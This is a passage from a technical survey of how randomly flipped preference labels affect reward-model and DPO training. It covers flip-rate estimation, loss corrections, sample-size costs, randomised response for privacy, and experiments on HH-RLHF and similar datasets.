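Fujisawa and colleagues estimate ε without repeated labels or known answers. They train with a loss that nearly ignores labels that have very low probability under the model, then calculate what share of the dataset the model accounts for and count the rest as flipped. The method assumes that flipped labels have a likelihood close to zero under the trained model. This assumption is reasonable for a gap of 6, where a label for the worse response has a probability of 0.25%, but not for a gap of 1, where it has a probability of 27%.

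On the film reviews, which again excluded close pairs, the estimates were accurate up to a flip rate of 0.2 and then levelled off. At a true rate of 0.4, the estimate also depended heavily on γ, a setting that controls how strongly the loss discounts unlikely labels. It was 0.24 at γ = 2 (the paper's default), 0.31 at γ = 4 and 0.44 at γ = 8. A developer who did not know the true rate would have no obvious reason to choose a γ that gives an accurate estimate.

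For Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, the method estimates a flip rate of about 0.25. Fujisawa and colleagues found that in many of the pairs it rejected, both responses gave information that a model should have refused to give. The responses in such pairs may be close in quality, so the estimate probably includes a good deal of choice randomness. It is also far from the 0.1 that worked best for rDPO on the same data, but that value came from tuning and may not be the true rate either.

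A developer can't choose ε by comparing the unbiased loss on held-out labels. Whenever the average margin is positive, the term −εz/(1 − 2ε) makes the loss fall as the assumed rate rises, so the highest rate tried would always have the lowest loss. A developer can instead fit ε as another parameter in the likelihood, which doesn't have this problem, but the estimate then depends on the Bradley-Terry model and on having enough unequal pairs.

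Estimating the overall rate is still easier than finding the individual flips. Luo and colleagues prove that no method can find every flip in a large dataset with one label per pair if a fixed share of the pairs have bounded gaps and flips are as common as non-flips. Their sufficient condition for finding every flip is that every gap exceeds log n by a small factor, where n is the number of comparisons. For 20,000 comparisons, log n is 9.9, and with a gap that large the worse response would win about one time in 20,000.

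### What a wrong flip rate does

Suppose that the true flip rate is ε but the developer corrects for a rate of e. The fitted probability then satisfies

fitted probability − 1/2 = (1 − 2ε)/(1 − 2e) × (p − 1/2).

If e is set too low, some of the shrinkage remains. If e is set too high, the correction pushes the probabilities past their true values, and for large gaps it gives a probability above 1. The table shows the fitted gaps when the true flip rate is 0.2.

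| True gap | e = 0 | e = 0.1 | e = 0.2 | e = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.57 | 0.72 | 1.00 | 1.71 |
| 2.5 | 1.12 | 1.50 | 2.50 | no limit |

At e = 0.3, this happens for every gap above 1.61. The fitted gap then grows without bound under both the unbiased loss and the likelihood, even with unlimited data. As the gap grows, the likelihood loss falls by less and less because it is bounded, while the unbiased loss keeps falling at a steady rate.

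Overcorrection, like undercorrection, can reverse a ranking even when each compared pair's fitted gap has the right sign. Suppose that A is 1.5 above X, that B is 1.6 above X in two steps of 0.8, and that annotators never compare A with B. Correcting with e = 0.3 gives A a fitted gap of 3.72 above X, while B's two steps add up to 2.59, so A ranks above B although B is better.

In the simulation by Luo and colleagues, correcting for flips when there were none increased the error. The relative error was 0.16 for the logistic loss, compared with 0.31 for the likelihood and 0.45 for the unbiased loss, both of which were set to a positive flip rate. Whether the flips are random also matters. In *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026), a correction for independent random flips performed well on such flips but not when an attacker chose which labels to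 reverse.

### When the flip rate is known by design

Developers know the exact flip rate if they set it themselves, which they can do to protect people whose preferences might reveal sensitive information, for example about politics or health. They can use randomised response, a method Stanley Warner proposed in 1965 for survey questions. Each person's device reverses the label with a fixed probability before sending it, so nobody who sees the label can be sure what the person chose.

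Chowdhury, Zhou and Natarajan (2024), in *Differentially Private Reward Estimation with Preference Feedback*, apply this to reward models. Their privacy standard, label differential privacy, limits how much a reported label can reveal about the true one. Changing the true label may change the probability of any report by a factor of at most exp(b), where b is called the privacy budget and a smaller budget means stronger privacy. (The privacy literature usually writes ε for this budget.) The corresponding flip rate is

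ε = 1 / (1 + exp(b)).

A privacy budget of 1 requires flipping 26.9% of labels, a budget of 2 requires 11.9%, and a budget of 3 requires 4.7%. At a budget of 0, the flip rate is one half and the labels carry no information. The formula also gives log((1 − ε)/ε) = b. The left side is the largest gap that the uncorrected logistic loss can fit to flipped labels, so no pair's fitted gap can exceed the privacy budget.

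For rewards that are linear in known features, both corrections have a proven error bound. The bound for the likelihood holds only if the privacy budget exceeds the largest reward gap that the assumptions allow. If that gap is 5, the flip rate must be below 0.7%, which gives very weak privacy. The bound for the unbiased loss holds for every positive budget, but the size of the weights must be limited so that the loss can't fall forever. The likelihood's bound is restricted because the proof can't handle the likelihood's lack of convexity at higher flip rates. This doesn't show that the likelihood performs worse in practice.

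Even here, the known rate covers only the deliberate flips. If annotators already reverse 5% of labels by mistake and the device then flips 11.9%, the combined rate is 15.7%, because some labels get reversed twice. Correcting for 11.9% recovers what the annotators reported, including their 5% of mistakes.

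## How many extra comparisons does a flip rate cost?

Flips make each label less informative, so training needs more comparisons even when the loss has the right minimiser. The standard result is that a flip rate of ε multiplies the number of comparisons needed by 1/(1 − 2ε)². This factor is accurate for pairs of nearly equal quality, but too low for pairs in which one option is much better and for learning the sizes of reward gaps.

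### A majority vote on one pair

Suppose that n annotators independently label the same pair, and that the better response wins each label with probability p̃. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far an average of independent draws is likely to stray from its expected value. Here it gives

P(the better response fails to win a majority) ≤ exp(−2n(p̃ − 1/2)²) = exp(−2n(1 − 2ε)²(p − 1/2)²).

The flip rate affects the inequality only through the product (1 − 2ε)²n, which is the effective sample size: n labels with flip rate ε have the same guarantee as (1 − 2ε)²n clean labels. The last column of the table shows how many labels the inequality requires to guarantee a correct majority with 95% probability when the reward gap is 1.

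| Flip rate | Factor 1/(1 − 2ε)² | Effective size of 100,000 comparisons | Labels for a gap of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100,000 | 29 |
| 10% | 1.56 | 64,000 | 44 |
| 20% | 2.78 | 36,000 | 78 |
| 30% | 6.25 | 16,000 | 176 |
| 40% | 25 | 4,000 | 702 |

Hoeffding's inequality overestimates how many labels are needed. By exact calculation, 11 clean labels are enough for a gap of 1, and 35 are enough at a flip rate of 20%. The ratio is then 3.2 rather than 2.78, and it grows as the gap widens. If the better response always wins before flipping, one clean label is enough, but seven are needed when 20% of labels are flipped.

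No method can avoid the factor. Suppose we only need to decide whether A wins with probability 1/2 + a or 1/2 − a. If a is small, each label adds about 8a² on average to the log odds in favour of the truth. Flips multiply a by 1 − 2ε, so they multiply the evidence in each label by (1 − 2ε)².

### Many pairs at once

A reward model has to choose one scoring function for all pairs. Angluin and Laird analyse this choice for N candidate rules, one of which always gives the correct label. A candidate that gets a share τ of the inputs wrong disagrees with flipped labels at a rate of ε + τ(1 − 2ε), while the correct rule disagrees at a rate of ε. Applying Hoeffding's inequality to this difference shows that

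(2 / (τ²(1 − 2ε)²)) × log(2N/δ)

examples are enough. With probability at least 1 − δ, the candidate with the fewest disagreements then has an error rate of at most τ.

Without flips, (1/τ) × log(N/δ) examples are enough, because a single contradiction eliminates a candidate. The bound for flipped labels has τ² instead of τ, so high accuracy would require many more examples. But Angluin and Laird report that Laird had already found a better bound in 1987, which grows only as 1/τ. *Randomized Hypotheses and Minimum Disagreement Hypothesis for Learning with Noise* extends Laird's result to infinite sets of rules. Up to logarithmic factors, learning then takes on the order of d/(τ(1 − 2ε)²) examples, where d is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that the rules can label in every possible way. Hans Simon, and later Javed Aslam and Scott Decatur, proved lower bounds with the same factor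 in the 1990s.

Those results assume that some candidate is perfect on clean labels. More often none is, and the excess error over the best candidate then shrinks as 1/√n. Van Rooyen and Williamson (2015) study this case for many kinds of corrupted data in *Learning in the Presence of Corruption*. Correcting a loss for flips can increase its largest value by a factor of up to 1/(1 − 2ε), and their upper bound on the error grows by the same factor. Offsetting this takes 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many examples, or 2.78 times at a flip rate of 20%. Their general lower bound only shows that at least 1/(1 − 2ε) times as many are needed, or 1.67 times at the same flip rate.

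They don't know in general whether the upper or lower bound is loose, although they report that the gap closes in specific cases. For symmetric flips, the lower bound is loose. It uses the variational distance to measure how well labels separate two hypotheses, and flips multiply that distance by 1 − 2ε. Flips multiply the Kullback-Leibler divergence by at most (1 − 2ε)², so using the divergence instead improves the lower bound accordingly.

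"Flips mainly shrink the sample" means that if a method's error on n clean comparisons is of order f(n), its error on n comparisons with flip rate ε is of order f((1 − 2ε)²n), and both approach the same limit. This holds only if the flips don't change the loss's minimiser. In the earlier chain of comparisons, minimising the uncorrected logistic loss converged to the wrong ranking, so extra data could not help.

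Not knowing ε adds little to the sample size in Angluin and Laird's setting. Their procedure tries upper limits on ε of 1/4, 3/8, 7/16 and so on, and stops when some candidate's disagreement rate falls clearly below the current limit. The number of examples it uses still grows as 1/(1 − 2ε)², apart from a logarithmic factor.

Computing time can be a bigger problem than the extra comparisons. Angluin and Laird show that finding the rule with the fewest disagreements with the labels is NP-complete even for some very simple rules, so an efficient general method probably doesn't exist. Parity functions, which check whether an odd number of selected bits are 1, are easy to learn from clean labels, but when Kearns wrote, nobody knew how to learn them efficiently from labels with random flips.

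A similar difficulty may affect linear reward models. Diakonikolas, Diakonikolas and colleagues (2023), in *Information-Computation Tradeoffs for Learning Margin Halfspaces with Random Classification Noise*, study linear classifiers whose inputs all lie at least a fixed distance from the boundary. The number of examples needed in principle grows as 1/τ, where τ is the error rate, but their efficient algorithm needs a number that grows as 1/τ². They prove lower bounds for two broad families of algorithms, which suggest that no efficient method can improve on 1/τ² growth. At an error rate of 1%, the difference is a factor of about 100.

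### Bounds for preference data

For rDPO, Chowdhury and colleagues bound how far the trained model's expected true reward falls below that of the optimal model. With n comparisons and d adjustable weights, the shortfall is at most of order

(1/(1 − 2ε)) × √(d/n).

To keep the same guarantee, the number of comparisons, n, must grow by a factor of 1/(1 − 2ε)². The theorem assumes that ε is known, that weights and features are bounded, and that the model is log-linear, meaning that its weights multiply fixed features of each response. It also requires the starting model's responses to vary in every direction of the feature space (good feature coverage). If the sampled pairs miss some directions, the bound gains a term that shrinks only as n^(−1/4) and doesn't depend on ε.

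The order of growth leaves out large constants. The sufficient number of comparisons is proportional to 1/s², where s is the slope of σ at the largest reward gap the assumptions allow. For a gap of 5, 1/s² is about 22,600. The theorem is therefore more useful for comparing flip rates than for deciding how many comparisons to collect. When the features change during training, as in most neural networks, the bound on the error in the weights contains a term that doesn't shrink as n grows. That term increases with the flip rate, so the theorem doesn't show that more data can compensate for flips in such networks.

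The paper on private reward estimation by Chowdhury and colleagues supplies a lower bound. In the setting of randomised response, they prove that any estimator of a linear Bradley-Terry reward has an expected squared error of at least order

(d/n) × (1 + 1/(exp(b) − 1)²),

where b is the privacy budget. In terms of the flip rate, the factor in brackets is 1 + ε²/(1 − 2ε)². The matching factor in their upper bound for the unbiased loss is 1/(1 − 2ε)². At ε = 0.4 the two factors are 5 and 25, and at other flip rates they are closer together. The bounds therefore agree up to a constant, provided that the rewards and features are bounded. The lower bound applies to every way of randomising labels that meets the same privacy standard, so a scheme other than flipping could save at most a constant factor.

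### Learning the size of a gap costs more

The factor 1/(1 − 2ε)² understates the cost of learning how much better one response is. Fisher information measures how precisely labels determine a quantity. With many labels, the variance of the best estimate is about 1 divided by the number of labels times the information in each. For the reward gap Δ, a label carries

(dp̃/dΔ)² / (p̃(1 − p̃)).

Without flips, the slope dp/dΔ is p(1 − p), so the information is also p(1 − p). Flips multiply the slope by 1 − 2ε and change the variance in the denominator. The number of flipped labels that are worth one clean label is therefore

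p̃(1 − p̃) / ((1 − 2ε)² p(1 − p)).

| Flip rate | p = 0.5 | p = 0.73 | p = 0.9 | p = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.56 | 1.72 | 2.56 | 15.2 |
| 20% | 2.78 | 3.26 | 5.94 | 45.9 |
| 30% | 6.25 | 7.68 | 15.6 | 134 |
| 40% | 25 | 31.5 | 67.7 | 607 |

The ratio equals the standard factor for an even pair and grows without limit as p approaches 1. With clean labels, the worse response wins 1% of the time at a gap of 4.6 and 0.1% of the time at a gap of 6.9. With 20% flips, those rates become 20.6% and 20.06%, which take far more comparisons to tell apart.

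In a reward model that is linear in known features, both the direction and the length of the weight vector must be estimated from the labels. The direction fixes the ranking, and the length sets the scale. Suppose that equal numbers of pairs have gaps Δ of 1, 2.2 and 4.6, and that the part of the feature difference that doesn't affect the gap is independent of it. A pair's information about the direction is then proportional to its information about Δ, and its information about the scale is proportional to Δ² times its information about Δ. The table gives the number of comparisons each corrected loss needs at a known flip rate of 20%, as a multiple of the number the logistic loss needs on clean labels.

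| Loss | Direction of the weights | Scale of the rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood with flips | 3.9 | 6.1 |
| Unbiased | 5.5 | 15.3 |

Estimating the scale takes more comparisons because it depends more on the large gaps, which flips obscure. The unbiased loss needs more data than the likelihood because it doesn't reduce the weight of lopsided pairs, where most labels for the worse response are flips. This calculation assumes a large sample. In the simulation by Luo and colleagues, the likelihood's advantage was much smaller.

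### New pairs or repeated labels

A developer can spend three labels on three new pairs, or collect all three on one pair and keep the majority choice. Suppose that one response in each pair is clearly better and that annotators flip labels independently at a rate of 20%. The majority is wrong with probability

3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.104.

One pair with this lower flip rate has an effective size of (1 − 0.208)² = 0.63. Three pairs with one label each have an effective size of 3 × 0.36 = 1.08, so labeling new pairs is more useful than relabeling the same one.

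The order reverses when producing a new pair costs more than 1.7 times as much as labelling it once. Three labels per pair then give more effective comparisons for the same money. This threshold falls as the flip rate rises, from 4.1 at 10% flips to 0.7 at 40%. Repeated labelling is the only option when the supply of pairs is fixed and every pair already has a label.

For close pairs, taking the majority of three labels loses some information. If one label favors the better item with probability 1/2 + a, where a is small, the majority favors it with probability of about 1/2 + 1.5a. The majority therefore carries about 2.25 times the information of one label, instead of three times. Keeping the three labels as separate training examples avoids this loss. On average, they carry as much Fisher information as labels on three similar pairs, but they cover less variety because they come from one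 pair, and a model with d unknown weights needs at least d different pairs.

Van Rooyen and Williamson propose a rule for choosing between data sources with different noise rates and prices. Under the version based on their upper bound, the developer should buy first from the source with the highest (1 − 2ε)² per unit of cost. If careful annotators flip 5% of labels and hurried ones flip 20%, a hurried label is worth buying only if it costs less than 44% as much as a careful one. The version based on their lower bound uses 1 − 2ε without the square, which raises the limit to 67%. For random flips, the squared version is the better guide because the stronger lower bounds also contain the square.

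### Networks that can memorise flips

All these calculations assume that training averages over many labels. A large network can fit each flipped label separately, and its error rate on new pairs may then follow the flip rate, as it seemed to in the digit experiment. In that case, more pairs with the same flip rate would help little. Labeling each pair several times would help more, because taking the majority of three labels lowers the share of wrong labels from 20% to about 10%.

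Developers usually stop fine-tuning long before the loss reaches zero. *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (Im and Li, 2025) analyses this early stage, when the loss is still within a constant factor of its starting value. Its theorem covers ordinary DPO and several related losses, none of them corrected for flips.

They simplify the data considerably. Every comparison is between the same two one-token responses, and the prompt determines which is better. The network represents each prompt as a point on a sphere, and the points form two clusters, one for each correct answer. If the clusters are compact and far enough apart, and there are N training examples, the error rate on new prompts stays close to zero for every flip rate up to

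1/2 − C√(log N / N),

where C is larger for more diffuse clusters. The bound on the error rate doesn't contain ε. Solving for N shows that the guarantee requires a number of examples that grows as 1/(1 − 2ε)², apart from logarithmic factors. This is the same factor as in the majority vote.

Uncorrected losses probably work here because all margins are still close to zero. The logistic loss is nearly a straight line there, like the unhinged loss, so its slope is about the same for every comparison. Flips multiply the average gradient by 1 − 2ε without changing its direction, and the random error around that average shrinks as 1/√N. The theorem doesn't cover later training, when the network could begin to memorise individual labels.

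Im and Li first tested the prediction with a linear model on simulated clusters, using between 200 and 2,000 examples. Accuracy stayed high over a wider range of flip rates when the clusters were more compact or there were more examples. They then fine-tuned Llama models for two passes on statements about AI behaviour, with up to half of the labels flipped. Flips reduced accuracy less on statements about willingness to make "acausal trades" (deals between agents that can't communicate) than on statements about a desire to remove safety precautions. In Llama-3.1-8B, the average representations of the two classes were 18.3 apart for the first topic and 5.1 apart for the second. The instruction-tuned version of the model had the greatest separation between classes and was the most robust to flips, and a smaller model was lowest on both.

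These results support the claim that separation matters, but the task is easier than ordinary reward modelling. The network only has to sort prompts into two groups, whereas a reward model has to compare long responses that may differ in many ways.

Aouad and colleagues studied how much true reward a policy can gain from M comparisons. In their theory, the policy picks from responses whose true rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and the best of m draws exceeds the mean by about √(2 log m) standard deviations. The achievable gain therefore grows roughly as √(log M), unless a limit on how far the policy may move from the starting model stops it earlier.

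They tested this by training reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, labelled by a 70-billion-parameter reward model. For each dataset size, they used the trained model to select the best of up to 8,192 responses and recorded the highest true reward reached. With noiseless labels, the formula explained 99.2% of the variation in the smallest model's results. With Bradley-Terry labels, it explained 95.1%, and a formula with log M instead of its square root did equally well.

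Aouad and colleagues suggest that noisy labels need more comparisons before the predicted pattern is clear, but they didn't test larger datasets. Their proof can't be used to estimate how many more, because when the label noise is as large as the spread of true rewards, its allowance for ranking errors at 300,000 comparisons is more than 30,000 standard deviations of reward.

Choice randomness mostly changes labels in close pairs, so treating the 33.6% of labels that differed from the noiseless ones as random flips would wrongly imply that 9.3 times as many comparisons are needed. If random flips only reduced the effective sample size, a flip rate of 20% would reduce 300,000 comparisons to an effective 108,000, and a gain in final reward proportional to √(log M) would fall by only about 4%. At a flip rate of 40%, it would fall by about 14%.

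## What happens when labels are flipped at random in real preference data?

Experiments can test the effect predicted by the factor (1 − 2ε)². Researchers reverse a random share of the labels in an existing preference dataset, train on the result, and compare the outcome with training on the original labels. Because the added flips are random, these experiments meet the theory's main assumption. They violate other assumptions because the original labels already contain errors, the data are limited, and the models are neural networks rather than weighted sums of fixed features.

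### Two experiments from 2024

Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, trained Bradley-Terry reward models on four public datasets, starting from language models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters. They concluded that flips hardly affect performance until they reach 30% to 40% of labels. The table gives accuracy with 30% of labels flipped, as a percentage of the best accuracy for the same model and dataset.

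| Dataset | OPT-350M | TinyLlama-1B | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-7B-chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 88.6% | 90.1% | 78.9% | 92.7% |
| UltraFeedback | 95.0% | 95.4% | 93.3% | 93.6% |
| LMSYS | 94.9% | 95.4% | 94.6% | 92.4% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 92.6% | 94.4% | 84.9% | 90.7% |

These percentages look better than they are, because random guessing is right half the time. If a reward model's best accuracy is 70%, guessing reaches 71% of it. Keeping 95% would mean an accuracy of 66.5%, a small loss. But the 78.9% that Llama-2-7B kept on HH-RLHF would mean an accuracy of 55%, and the model would lose about three quarters of its lead over guessing. The chat version of the same model kept 92.7%, so the low figure may come from one bad training run.

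The flips changed the predicted probabilities more than they changed accuracy, which depends only on which response scores higher. As the flip rate rose, the probabilities moved towards 50%, as the theory predicts. Shen and colleagues also measured calibration error, the average difference between a model's predicted probabilities and how often the predicted outcomes occur. With 30% of UltraFeedback labels flipped, calibration error fell from 0.183 to 0.086. The original model was overconfident, and the flips happened to bring its probabilities closer to its real accuracy. The drop doesn't mean that the model had learned more, since a model that always predicts 50% would have no calibration error on this test.

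The other early experiment, in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, measured how label flips affect the trained policy. An 11-billion-parameter reward model served as the true reward and labelled pairs of summaries and pairs of chat responses. Gao and colleagues flipped 5% to 50% of these labels, trained a 770-million-parameter model on them with DPO, and counted how often its responses beat the starting model's. Below a flip rate of 30%, raising the rate by ten percentage points lowered the win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase could lower it by 20 to 30 points. The trained model won more than half of the comparisons at 45% flips, but fewer than half at 50%.

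The sample-size factor predicts this shape. The summary data had four pairs for each of 93,000 training prompts, or about 370,000 pairs. Raising the flip rate from 10% to 20% reduces the effective sample size from about 240,000 pairs to 130,000, which probably matters little. Raising the rate from 40% to 45% reduces the effective size from 15,000 to 3,700.

Gao and colleagues tried several remedies. Holding the policy closer to the starting model didn't help, and neither did dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training. Discarding the pairs with the smallest reward gaps didn't help either, because random flips are just as common among the pairs that remain.

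The same filter did help when the wrong labels came from choice randomness, which causes errors mainly in close pairs. Without filtering, choice randomness and random flips did similar harm at the same share of wrong labels. Theory predicts a modest difference. If the reward gaps are normally distributed and 45% of labels are wrong, each label with choice randomness should be worth about 2.5 labels with random flips. That is equivalent to lowering the flip rate from 45% to 42%, a difference that variation between training runs could easily hide.

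### Flips compared with missing data

If flips mainly shrink the effective sample, training on flipped labels should work about as well as training on a smaller clean dataset. Shen and colleagues also varied the size of their datasets, which allows a rough check. A flip rate of 30% reduces the effective sample to 16% of its original size, equivalent to halving the dataset about 2.6 times. On PKU-SafeRLHF, each doubling of the data raised accuracy by 2.4% to 4.7%, depending on the model. Flips should therefore lower accuracy by about 6% to 12%, and the measured drops were 6% to 15% of the best accuracy.

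The prediction is less accurate for HH-RLHF. On that dataset, 10% to 25% of the data was enough to reach 95% of the accuracy achieved with all of it, so an effective sample of 16% should lose only around 5%. The measured losses ranged from 7% to 21%.

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (Duan, Rong and colleagues, 2026) indirectly supports the comparison with missing data. It proposes a reward model that builds each score from a small number of non-negative factors. With 40,000 training pairs and a 40% noise rate, this model beat the ordinary Bradley-Terry model by up to 16.7%. But it already led by up to 13.3 points without added noise, so its advantage isn't specific to flips.

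On RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, it also did as well with 1,000 pairs as the ordinary model did with 20,000. If the noise rate counts reversed labels, 40,000 pairs with 40% noise are equivalent to 1,600 clean pairs. A method that works well with 1,600 clean pairs should therefore work well on the noisy set too, even without any special resistance to flips.

### How much the margins shrink

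The most detailed measurements are in *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026). Wu trained Bradley-Terry reward models for one pass on the 160,800 pairs of HH-RLHF, with 0%, 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of labels flipped. Some models started from DeBERTa-v3-base (86 million parameters) and the others from Gemma-2-2B (2 billion). Wu used five random seeds for DeBERTa and three for Gemma, and tested every model on 8,552 pairs with no added flips.

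DeBERTa's accuracy fell by 0.9 percentage points when 10% of the labels were flipped, 2.5 at 20% and 4.5 at 30%. At 50% it had fallen by 17.4 points, to chance level, which implies an accuracy of about 67% without added flips. The average margin, the recorded winner's score minus the loser's, shrank at much lower flip rates. According to curves that Wu fitted to the results, it halved at a flip rate of 16.3% for DeBERTa and 32.6% for Gemma.

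In theory, flips multiply small gaps by 1 − 2ε, so small gaps halve at a flip rate of 25%. Larger gaps halve earlier. Setting the fitted gap to Δ/2 and solving for the flip rate gives

halving rate = σ(Δ/2) × σ(−Δ/2),

which is 23.5% for a gap of 1, 17.3% for a gap of 2.5 and 4.5% for a gap of 6.

A halving point of 16.3% therefore corresponds to a gap of 2.7. At that gap the better response should win 94% of the time, which is hard to reconcile with DeBERTa's accuracy of 67%. If the model's probabilities were accurate and its gaps normally distributed, an accuracy of 67% would imply a halving point of about 22%. The difference could come from overconfidence of the kind Shen and colleagues found, which makes the margins on clean labels larger than the labels justify.

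Gemma's halving point of 32.6% is a bigger problem for the theory, because in theory every gap halves at a flip rate of 25% or lower. Wu suggests that larger models tolerate more corruption, but the theoretical limit doesn't depend on model size. The 32.6% estimate is uncertain because Wu tested no flip rates between 30% and 50%, so it depends on the shape of the fitted curve. Still, the curve puts Gemma's margin above half its original size at 30% flips, where the theory allows at most 40%. Margins may shrink less in a short training run than at the minimum of the loss, because the usual optimisers for language models rescale their steps when gradients get smaller. These results support the prediction that moderate flip rates shrink margins substantially, but they don't confirm the exact factor.

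The flips made models less confident without making them confidently wrong. For DeBERTa, high-confidence correct predictions fell from 39% of test pairs to almost none when half the labels were flipped, while high-confidence wrong predictions did not become more common.

Individual rankings changed more than accuracy did. The table compares DeBERTa models trained on flipped labels with those trained on the original labels. Its last two columns can be calculated from the others, because whenever two models order a pair differently, exactly one matches the test label.

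| Added flips | Drop in accuracy | Pairs ordered differently | Only the model without added flips is right | Only the model with added flips is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 points | 11.3% | 6% | 5% |
| 30% | 4.5 points | 20.4% | 12% | 8% |
| 50% | 17.4 points | 43.7% | 31% | 13% |

When 30% of the labels are flipped, the trained model orders one pair in five differently from a model trained on clean labels. Many of these changes don't affect the overall accuracy, because pairs the model newly gets right offset pairs it newly gets wrong. Some of the changes would happen without any flips, since two training runs on the same labels also disagree about close pairs. Comparing two models trained on clean labels would show how many changes to expect without flips.

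A developer with a clean reference model could detect the damage by comparing predictions pair by pair. Wu found that a statistical test of this kind always detected 20% flips and detected 10% flips in 64% of comparisons. But developers rarely have a reference model they know to be clean.

Flips also made the scores depend more on length. The correlation between a response's length and its reward rose from 0.16 without added flips to 0.29 at 30%. Wu reports a rise to 0.39 at 50%, but 0.39 is a rank correlation and 0.16 is a Pearson correlation. The Pearson correlation at 50% was 0.15. The rank correlation still shows that a model trained on meaningless labels can order responses partly by length. Random label errors can produce scores that follow a pattern, because they can make the scores vary with whatever feature differs most between responses.

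### Accuracy on imperfect test labels

Accuracy is harder to interpret when the test labels contain flips too. Suppose that a reward model agrees with a share a of the labels before flipping, and that flips then reverse test labels at a rate of ε. The model agrees with a recorded label if it was right and the label stayed the same, or if it was wrong and the label was reversed. Its measured accuracy is therefore

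a(1 − ε) + (1 − a)ε = ε + (1 − 2ε)a.

If each label is flipped with probability ε = 0.25, a model with a true accuracy of 80% scores 65% against those labels, and a perfect model scores 75%. The flips multiply differences in accuracy between models by 1 − 2ε, so a real improvement of 4 points is measured as 2 points.

Wu added no flips to the test labels, but estimates that 10% to 15% of the labels in HH-RLHF were already wrong. If those errors are random flips, DeBERTa's true accuracy without added flips was between 72% and 75%, and adding 30% flips lowered it by 5.6 to 6.4 points rather than the measured 4.5. Accuracy still falls slowly after this correction.

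The estimate is doubtful. Wu derives it from the 63% agreement between researchers and annotators on this dataset, but by the earlier formula for agreement between annotators, 63% is compatible with any flip rate up to 24.5%, depending on how many pairs are close.

Errors in the training labels combine with the added flips. If the existing rate is δ and researchers flip a further share s at random, the combined rate is

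ε = δ + s − 2δs,

because some labels get reversed twice. Adding 30% flips to labels with an existing flip rate of 15% gives 36%. Wu calls the two rates additive, which is nearly true when both are small but would give 45% here.

Wu also recommends reading the halving points in terms of total noise. However, the combined rate ε satisfies 1 − 2ε = (1 − 2δ)(1 − 2s), so the existing flips shrink small gaps by the same factor at every added rate. Small gaps therefore halve when the added rate reaches 25%, whatever the existing rate. The halving formula also holds for larger gaps if Δ is the gap the model learns before anyone adds flips.

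### Random replacement and graded labels

Some researchers replace labels with random ones instead of reversing them. With two possible labels, replacing a share q of them at random is equivalent to a flip rate of q/2. The same conversion applies to the random answers that Christiano and colleagues assumed.

Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, randomly replaced graded labels in HelpSteer2, where annotators rate each pair on a seven-point scale from −3 (the first response is much worse) to +3 (it is much better), with 0 for a tie. A random replacement reverses the preferred response with probability 3/7 and produces a tie with probability 1/7. If each tie counts as half a preference for either response, the equivalent flip rate is again q/2. But a random replacement can also mark the worse response as much better, and a loss that uses the grades gives such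 a label more influence than one that marks a slight preference.

They trained Llama-3.1-8B with a loss that learns how large a reward gap each grade represents, then measured its accuracy on two standard tests.

| Labels replaced | Equivalent flip rate | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 84.3% | 65.4% |
| 25% | 12.5% | 80.4% | 65.5% |
| 50% | 25% | 75.7% | 62.9% |
| 75% | 37.5% | 72.2% | 59.7% |
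| 100% | 50% | 53.2% | 45.2% |

Even with 75% of labels replaced, the model orders 72% of the RewardBench pairs correctly. The standard factor reduces the 8,677 training comparisons to an effective size of about 540. Part of the result may be explained by the use of grades, which carry more information than binary labels. The rest probably comes from the starting model, which already represents many differences between good and bad responses, so training it to use them takes few comparisons.

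Afsharrad and colleagues also moved labels one step up or down the scale. Accuracy on RewardBench stayed between 80.8% and 84.6% even when they moved every label. A one-step move never reverses a preference. It turns a slight preference into either a tie or a stronger preference in the same direction, so these results aren't evidence of robustness to flips. They do show how much accuracy can vary by chance, because the lowest score came with 75% of labels moved and the highest with all of them moved. Part of the 3.9-point drop at 25% replacement may also be chance.

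Accuracy on individual categories can also mislead. The model trained on entirely random labels got 66.8% of RewardBench's reasoning pairs right, while the model with half of its labels replaced got 61.9%. Random labels can't teach reasoning, so the first model's scores probably followed some surface feature that happens to distinguish the correct answers in that category, much as Wu's scores followed length.

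### Reversing only the closest or the clearest pairs

Wu also trained models on data with labels reversed by margin instead of at random. One set of models had the 30% of pairs with the smallest margins reversed, and another had the 30% with the largest margins reversed. Reversing the smallest-margin pairs nearly destroyed the signal for both DeBERTa and Gemma. DeBERTa then ordered 40% of test pairs differently from the model trained without added flips, almost as many as with 50% random flips. Reversing the largest-margin pairs left the signal mostly intact, and DeBERTa ordered 23% of test pairs differently, about the same as with 30% random flips.

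This doesn't contradict the theorems, which assume the same flip rate for every pair, below one half. Here 30% of all labels are wrong, but the flip rate is 100% on the chosen pairs and zero on the rest. Every chosen pair therefore trains the model toward the opposite of its original label, and more data of the same kind would only reinforce the error. The overall share of wrong labels can't predict the harm by itself. The test doesn't show what happens when annotators find close pairs difficult. If they guess on those pairs, the flip rate is 50%, which makes the labels uninformative but not systematically wrong.

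It is hard to explain why reversing the closest pairs did more harm, because a simple calculation predicts the opposite. If the reward is linear in the features and the gaps are small and normally distributed, a pair's contribution to the learned direction is proportional to the square of its gap. This is because a larger gap makes the labels more one-sided and also moves the weights more. The closest 30% of pairs then supply 1.5% of the total, and the clearest 30% supply 78%. Reversing the closest pairs should therefore weaken the signal by 3%, while reversing the clearest should reverse the whole ranking. With larger gaps the difference is less extreme, but reversing the clearest pairs should still do more harm.

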